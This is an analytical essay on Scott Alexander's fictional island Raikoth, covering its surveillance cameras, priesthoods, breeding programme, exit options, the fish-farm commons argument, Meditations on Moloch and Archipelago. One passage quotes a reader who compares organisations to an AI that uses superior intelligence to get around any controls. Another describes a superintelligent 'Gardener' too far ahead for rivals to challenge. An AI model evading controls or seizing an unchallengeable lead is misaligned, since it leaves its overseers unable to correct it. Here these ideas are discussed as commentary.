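That is a reasonable choice in a murder case, but the islanders also use Third Eyes against people who drop litter or play loud music. A Slate Star Codex post on the island's cities explains that a witness first asks the offender to stop and, if that fails, gives the police a recording. The penalty for littering is indefinite exile to a monastery. The password doesn't protect the offender, because the footage comes from someone else's camera. Even people who refuse to wear a Third Eye appear in their neighbours' recordings.

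### Who watches the priests?

Fnord objected that people find ways around any technical safeguard, especially if they can get hold of the equipment. They might feed a camera false recordings, or learn to detect when it is on. Fnord thought the Third Eye would be a good addition to a system that already worked, but would not reliably support one that depended on it. Another reader proposed giving everyone a copy of the database, as with Bitcoin. That might reveal whether someone had altered a recording after upload, but it would not show whether the camera had filmed a real event.

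Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, wrote that the design was "scarily" close to the police system he had imagined. He worried that both relied on one class of people to be incorruptible, without incentives or checks that would work. Alexander answered that a jury could replace the priests. Its members could come from another region, receive the password without learning the accused's name, and return the same short answer, though they would be more likely to gossip than a priest. Alexander admitted that whoever owned the database could still insert false videos, but he hoped cryptography could prevent this.

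Max's objection matters most when a Priest of Truth comes under suspicion. These priests wear the largest and most sophisticated Third Eyes on the island, but other Priests of Truth run the database. A colleague therefore watches the suspect's recordings, knowing that a "yes" could send the suspect into the volcano. Juries would remove this serious conflict of interest.

The Priests of Joy, who maintain the Angels and adjust their algorithms, are harder to check. A reader, nemryn, asked what would stop them from changing the calculations in their own favour, "consciously or not". Alexander replied that there are only about 500 of them, so they could not take much power or money. He added that the important rules are in the holy book, which they can hardly edit, and that what they control is more like the choice between sorting Reddit posts by "hot" or "best". He also mentioned the islanders'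 moral education and the strict punishment of corruption, which he later described in the post on Third Eyes.

Alexander's answers deal better with theft than with bias. The choice between "hot" and "best" determines what millions of people read, and a similar choice in Raikoth could determine which proposals the government considers. The priests might use it to favour a city or a theory they sincerely believed in, and cameras would record no bribe. Because there are few priests, they could also act together more easily, and their Archpriest is the formal head of government. In the older version on MicrasWiki, Priests of Truth handle the technical side, while Priests of Joy make only "friendly amendments" and fill in what the computers can't calculate. This division gives each order some chance to notice the other's mistakes.

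A reader called muflax made the most general criticism, asking why the whole system wasn't horribly corrupt. Officials could gradually widen the exceptions that keep their recordings private, or make other people pay for their own exploitation without committing a specific crime that anyone could report. A Third Eye might catch a mugger, muflax thought, but not a clever sociopath who designs the incentives. Muflax argued that an organisation, "like an AI", follows its incentives and uses its superior intelligence and power to get around any controls, and saw "no middle ground between Friendly and Cthulhu", meaning a machine that truly shares human goals and a monster.

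Alexander never replied. Muflax was right that cameras are much better at recording a bribe than at exposing bad incentives. But the claim that there is no middle ground between perfectly benevolent and monstrous goes too far, and muflax's own account of democracy contradicts it. Muflax wrote that democracies, which are neither, work because they are inefficient and make power hard to exert. That account makes Raikoth look worse, though, because the Archangel removes much of the inefficiency that muflax thought kept people safe.

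### Shaping the population

The islanders rely on personal virtue as well as supervision. They call themselves Galisyin, "the gardened ones", and believe that even a perfect government can't help bad people. After a disaster eight hundred years ago, they decided that their virtues should be strong enough to survive the collapse of their society.

All men receive RISUG, a reversible contraceptive that blocks sperm, at about the age when students take a high-school health class. They can have it reversed for free at any time, but in practice they wait until they want a child. The state pays people to have and raise children, and it pays most to those who use sperm or eggs that the Priests of Truth have selected for signs of intelligence, compassion, sanity, health and creativity. Exile also keeps most serious criminals from having children on the island, at least for a time. MicrasWiki's version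 goes further, with "voluntary sterilization programs" and exile used to prevent a permanent underclass.

The Angels control the size of the population by paying parents, but Alexander himself gave a reason to doubt that this would work. When a reader suggested that islanders might want more children than he assumed, he replied that countries with low birth rates had tried making parenthood financially attractive and that it had "never really seemed to work".

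Over centuries, the programme has raised the average IQ to 130. It has also left many people with sensory disorders, which is one reason the cities limit noise so strictly. The gain in IQ matters because jimrandomh doubted that present-day America had enough suitable people to fill the priesthoods. Alexander was more hopeful. He wrote that hardly anyone but Blaise Pascal once understood probability, and that a large share of people can now tell whether a bet favours them.

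The breeding programme can also distort the census, as the departure of dissenters does. The state chooses the people whose preferences it will later satisfy, so it could raise its score by breeding people who are easy to please.

Schools continue the work by having pupils meditate for an hour a day for five to ten years, under the guidance of Priests of Beauty. In a class called Experimental Theology, pupils also take drugs such as LSD and psilocybin, which are supposed to make them more loving and energetic and strengthen their sense of community. Schools teach little history, science, music or grammar, on the assumption that bright children with free libraries will learn these by themselves.

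A third class teaches Kadhamic, critical thinking, game theory and the arguments for the Risurion-silk, along with the "heretical logics" that compete with it. Alexander called this class "the difference between dystopia and utopia", because it lets citizens understand the reasons for their society and decide whether to take part in its politics. But by the time pupils compare the official theory with its rivals, the state may have spent years changing their personalities in ways that make them fond of the community.

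Adults go on seeing Priests of Beauty, who act as counsellors and psychiatrists and may never report what they hear. Alexander had heard of suicidal people who told everyone except their psychiatrist about their thoughts of suicide, because they feared being committed to a hospital. He accepted that, under complete confidentiality, someone who confesses to doing something horrible will continue if the priest can't persuade them to stop and nobody else finds out.

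### Ways out

After school, young people tour the rest of the empire and the world, including the freest and richest regions and the most desperate ones. Alexander compared the tour to rumspringa, when Amish teenagers may try life outside their community. After the tour, young people can return to Raikoth, settle on the mainland with free language lessons, or join the colonies, whose people mostly reject the island's heavily ordered life. Most find the mainland "bizarre, off-putting, and barbaric" and go home.

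Adults can leave society without going abroad. The mountains have about a dozen monasteries, each the size of a small city, and several have sworn to accept anyone who wants to join. Some also take exiled criminals, who become full members and, like everyone else, must work if they want to eat. A surprising number stay after their sentences end. The land beyond the monasteries is frozen wilderness, with regions called Never-Go-Here and You-Will-Die. Anyone may live there. The islanders romanticise the people who do, and forbid development west of the mountains so that nobody will disturb them.

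Alexander relied heavily on these exits. When a reader, Nestor, asked why his utopia was so small, he said he was much more comfortable with a "somewhat repressive society" that people could leave than with a worldwide empire that offered no alternative. The tour is also his best answer to Mary's complaint that people born on the island never agreed to its rules, because it gives each generation a real chance to refuse them. Her objection still has some force. These children did not choose the island as their home, and only the young adults who reject its principles must give up family, friends and language.

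Leaving Raikoth also depends on other places accepting its people. A reader called Yadal thought a real country that permanently exiled its citizens would cause an international scandal, because everyone is supposed to have somewhere to go. Raikoth can offer its dissenters the mainland because the mainland accepts them, but Raikoth itself takes only immigrants who have learned fluent Kadhamic as adults. If every country set a test that hard, an islander who wanted to leave would have little choice beyond the colonies, a monastery or You-Will-Die.

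## How much of Alexander's later writing on coordination does Raikoth anticipate?

Littering can send an islander to one of those monasteries indefinitely, and Alexander's reason for the rule is close to what he later wrote about coordination. His May 2013 description of the island's cities treats the streets as a commons, which everyone shares and anyone can spoil. The islanders believe that dirty, cluttered surroundings harm people's health, intelligence and behaviour. Dropping one wrapper saves a walk to the bin and makes almost no difference, but if everyone reasons this way, the whole city lives in filth. Alexander wrote that the Shining Garden, the islanders' system of government, exists "to aggressively coordinate commons situations".

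Most of the other city rules follow the same logic. Nobody may drive inside the walls, because driving saves the driver time but exposes everyone else to noise and danger. The law also sets a decibel limit on noise and bans outdoor advertising as visual clutter.

Exile for littering fits the later writing on coordination less well. A penalty protects a commons if offenders lose more from it than they gain by spoiling the commons. Someone who drops a wrapper gains very little, and the Third Eyes make offenders easy to catch, so a small fine would be enough. The islanders choose exile because they see littering as deliberate contempt for the community and worry that whatever is wrong with the offender will spread. This reasoning is about bad character, and is closer to that behind their breeding programme than to managing a commons.

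Raikoth's housing resembles the later essays less closely. Most islanders live in yurts, which cost a few thousand dollars and need no mortgage. A reader expected rich families to compete by buying ever larger ones, and Alexander replied that at those prices people could compete for status "without breaking the bank". In 2014, he wrote about parents who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools and end up with the same houses and less free time. But yurts don't create more good locations, and another reader had already pointed out that a good location makes a home expensive even when the building is cheap.

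### The fish farms

Alexander worked through a numerical example of a commons problem in his FAQ against libertarianism, which raikoth.net once hosted. When he republished it as *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), he warned that it no longer fully reflected his views, though he didn't think any of it was outright false. The Nintil blog's reply, *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, dates the original to 2010 and a revision to 2013, so the argument is about as old as the public posts on Raikoth, and perhaps older.

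A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. In clean water each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If they all pollute, each loses $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm installs one, each earns $700.

Then a farmer called Steve turns his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. The others start to copy him. By the time 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve earns only $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter earn $300.

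More generally, if *k* farms pollute, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*. A farmer who turns off a filter adds one polluter, so that farmer's earnings rise from 700 − *k* to 999 − *k*, a gain of $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each, so the farms together are $700 worse off. Nobody can reverse the process alone either, because when all the farms pollute, a farmer who installs a filter pays $300 to get back $1.

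Steve proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 from the clean water that the others pay for, and the signatories begin to drop out again. Alexander concludes that the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone who doesn't filter. A fine of $300 a month would be just enough to make everyone filter, which would raise the farms' total profit from nothing to $700,000 a month, minus the cost of the king.

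A pact has better prospects than Alexander allowed. If *m* farms filter and the rest pollute, each member of the pact earns *m* − 300 dollars, so any 301 farms would earn more by filtering together than if everyone polluted. The farmers could also agree that the pact takes effect only if all thousand sign. Mike would then earn $700 by signing and nothing by refusing. He might still hold out for a bribe, and after signing, every farmer could gain $299 by secretly switching off the filter. Somebody has to enforce the agreement, but a court that upholds contracts could do so instead of a king. Alexander would probably have answered that this is still government. Elsewhere in the FAQ, he argued that a town whose residents must all join an association, pay dues and accept penalties has reinvented government.

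Alexander used the same reasoning to explain why boycotts seldom work. Suppose a company has a million customers who each pay $100 a year for its widgets, and it makes an extra $10 million a year by doing something that horrifies all of them. Its only rival charges $150. A customer who switches pays $50 more, and the company won't notice the $100 it loses. More than 100,000 customers would have to switch before the company had a reason to stop, and each of them would do better to let the others switch first. A vote to ban the practice avoids this problem, and so would Raikoth's census, where customers could register their disgust without buying a more expensive widget.

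### Moloch and the gardener

In *Meditations on Moloch* (30 July 2014), Alexander repeated the fish-farm story and credited the FAQ. The essay's title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, who used Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, as a name for whatever makes civilisation cruel. Alexander used the name for competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they value.

One of Alexander's examples is a colony of rats on an island with enough food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and their descendants gradually crowd out the artists, until the island has no art and all the rats are as hungry as before. He found the same pattern in arms races and in industries where an employer who raised wages would go bankrupt. He called these situations multipolar traps because they arise among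 many competitors, none of whom can escape alone.

He listed four things that keep such competition from destroying everything people care about. Resources are sometimes plentiful, and physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable. Companies and politicians must also satisfy customers and voters to some extent, and people can coordinate. Alexander thought new technology would weaken most of these protections. For instance, a coffee plantation has to offer tolerable conditions while it needs workers, but not once a robot can pick the coffee.

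Governments can provide the rules and enforcement that coordination requires. But officials compete for votes, donations and promotion, so they fall into traps of their own. Alexander saw the attraction of a king who has already won every competition and can act for the common good, though he warned that such a king might be Stalin. He wrote that monarchy was the only system that put the ruler beyond competition, apart from "a few very theoretical proposals like my Shining Garden", a reference to Raikoth.

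That remark is the clearest documented link between Raikoth and the essay. It also suggests that Alexander valued the island's government for being free of competition for power. A real king must keep competing because he depends on generals and officials who could replace him, whereas the Archangel doesn't run for office or rely on donors. But the citizens who supply its information still compete. The census resembles the lake, since each citizen can gain by exaggerating and everyone loses when the answers become worthless.

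Alexander argued that any society that fenced itself off to protect its values would eventually lose to outsiders who had sacrificed theirs, so he did not recommend the Shining Garden as the remedy. He instead wanted a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligent machine that shared human values and was too far ahead of its rivals for any of them to challenge it. The idea that one machine could gain such a lead came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

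Raikoth's machine and the Gardener both decide what serves human values and have the power to bring it about. But Alexander had defended Raikoth partly by arguing that people could leave it, and nobody could leave a garden that covered the universe. A machine that valued freedom might provide places for people who disliked its arrangements, but those people would still depend on its goodwill.

Raikoth also avoids the danger that worried Alexander most in the essay. In 2013, a reader asked why such an old and well-governed country had not become unimaginably rich. Alexander admitted he had "magicked away" the problem with telluric fields, imaginary forces that stop technology from advancing. The island can last for millennia partly because no one elsewhere can invent machines that would make its way of life uncompetitive.

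The larger difference is in what Alexander blamed for bad politics. In *Raikoth*, he mainly blamed language and disagreement. Kadhamic ended the worst disputes "almost overnight", and the Angels settled the rest. The fish farmers, however, all agree that they want a clean lake and that filters would give them one. They could say so in Kadhamic, with a probability attached to every sentence, and still turn their filters off. They would learn nothing new from a prediction market. In the essay, Alexander remarked that almost anyone can design a utopia, and that nobody needs persuading that smaller armies or hospitals that can read each other's records would be good. People don't get these things because no one has an incentive to go first.

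The Archangel could still save the lake by ordering everyone to filter. So Alexander had designed an institution that could solve coordination problems, though he explained it mainly as a cure for confusion. The emphasis changes between the two works, but the city rules show that he already had both ideas in May 2013.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, the Nintil blogger complained that Alexander seemed to assume people are 100% selfish, and thought that making them 95% selfish might change the outcome. On the lake, it would not if this meant only that farmers counted their neighbours' losses at 5% of their own. A farmer would then weigh a gain of $299 from not filtering against 999 × $0.05, or about $50. Filtering becomes worthwhile only at a weight of about 30%. But slightly unselfish people can achieve more by punishing cheats, as in the essay's example of students who discourage cheating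 by shunning classmates who do it.

### Archipelago

Less than two months before the Moloch essay, Alexander had described another political system in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). He began with a weakness in the liberal rule that people may live as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule permits tobacco billboards, even though they persuade people to smoke. If harm includes indirect damage to society, one side will use the rule to ban gay marriage and the other to ban religious schools. The two sides can argue for years about who is causing harm, and whichever is stronger will win.

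Alexander proposed letting groups with different values live apart. He imagined a wizard who discovers an unclaimed group of islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians form one community, believers in unregulated capitalism form another, and people who want to lose weight form a third where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts at work. Each community has its own charter and may choose any form of government, including absolute monarchy.

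A central government called UniGov keeps the peace and stops communities from polluting each other. It also lets each community decide how much outside media to allow. Its most important job is to protect people who want to leave, especially children. A girl who grows up atheist and lesbian in the Christian community can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If her neighbours try to stop her, UniGov will burn down their city. A UniGov representative also teaches every child a class about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital accepts anyone, and a group that likes none of the existing communities can ask for a ship.

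Like the communities in Archipelago, Raikoth's colonies give dissenters somewhere to go, but on a smaller scale. The island also exiles criminals to them, and one moral theory governs everyone who stays. Dissenters in Raikoth depend on the government they reject to help them leave, whereas in Archipelago a separate and stronger authority protects them.

This makes Archipelago a better answer to Mary, who objected that people born in Raikoth never agreed to its rules. But it brings back some of the arguments Alexander wanted to avoid. UniGov would have to decide which kinds of upbringing count as abuse. Its teachers are also supposed to give children a "non-brainwashed view of the world", which Christians and atheists would define differently. Whichever side controlled UniGov could impose its own idea of harm on everyone.

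In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a LessWrong writer objected that the plan depends on a wizard and on a government that solves every problem. The most useful thing the wizard provides is unclaimed land. Without it, a new community has to buy its territory or take it from someone, and poor dissenters would find it hardest to start over. But an ordinary federation could still adopt the guarantee of free travel and the class about other communities.

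### The game behind the essay

Alexander ran a game called Archipelago before he wrote the essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, and there is good evidence that the two share more than a name. An anonymous user of a text-comparison website uploaded two versions of the essay, both dated 7 June 2014. In what appears to be the earlier version, Alexander wrote that he had invented a role-playing game around the essay's utopia three years before, when he had not yet come across similar proposals by the philosopher Robert Nozick and the blogger Mencius Moldbug.

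According to this version, Micras was in decline by 2011, partly because its players wanted incompatible worlds. Some had knights on horseback and others had mile-long starships, and nobody could explain why the second group had not conquered the first. Alexander started a parallel game in which a goddess destroys civilisation and her viceroy, Omi Oitherion, gathers the survivors under a world government. Any group with a coherent philosophy could apply for a homeland and choose its level of technology and magic. A telluric field would keep the homeland at that level, and the government would protect it from invasion.

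About two dozen people joined the game. They founded liberal democracies, monasteries, socialist communes and a tribe of cannibals, and one player tried to recreate Plato's *Republic* in an underground cave. Activity died down after about a year. Several important players had left and Micras had recovered, but Alexander, who had given himself absolute power at the start, also admitted that he had tried to shape the story more than some people liked. UniGov is supposed to leave its communities alone, and in the only trial of the idea, Alexander found that difficult. But nobody in the game had a home or a job to lose, so it could not test whether people would really move.

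The names in this account match what Alexander wrote elsewhere. In a May 2013 comment on Raikothin literature, he listed a book about an apocalypse caused by Omi Oitherion and said it corresponded to the events of Archipelago. He dated the book to the year 4500, which falls in the second half of 2011 at one Micras year per real day. In the comments on *Things I Learned By Spending Five Thousand Years In An Alternate Universe*, the player ari also mentioned that Alexander had created a rival world and that one of his projects was a "quantum fork", an alternative timeline. The upload has no known author, but a forger would have needed to know a good deal about an obscure game.

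If the earlier text is authentic, the essay's wizard replaced Omi Oitherion. In that text, Omi rules Dragumve, the only city to survive the apocalypse more or less intact, and tells its quarrelling inhabitants that anyone who dislikes his rule may leave and found a city under his protection. In that case, Archipelago came from Micras, but from a game that ran alongside Raikoth, in which people with different values could live under different laws. In Raikoth itself, Alexander looked for the best way to combine everyone's values in one set of laws.

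### Prediction markets after Raikoth

Alexander also kept writing about prediction markets. In 2013 he imagined that, with enough time, money and publicity, the Angel of Evidence could forecast a policy's effects more accurately than even the Priests of Truth. He later published an FAQ about prediction markets on Astral Codex Ten and wrote regularly there about forecasting. By January 2026 he had accepted that conditional markets may not show what a policy would cause, but he had not given up on them.

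That doubt is much more damaging to Raikoth than to most uses of prediction markets. A government can use a market to forecast whether a rebellion will end by a certain year and plan around the forecast, without predicting the effects of any decision. The Archangel requires predictions of what would happen under each proposal, and it turns them directly into law.
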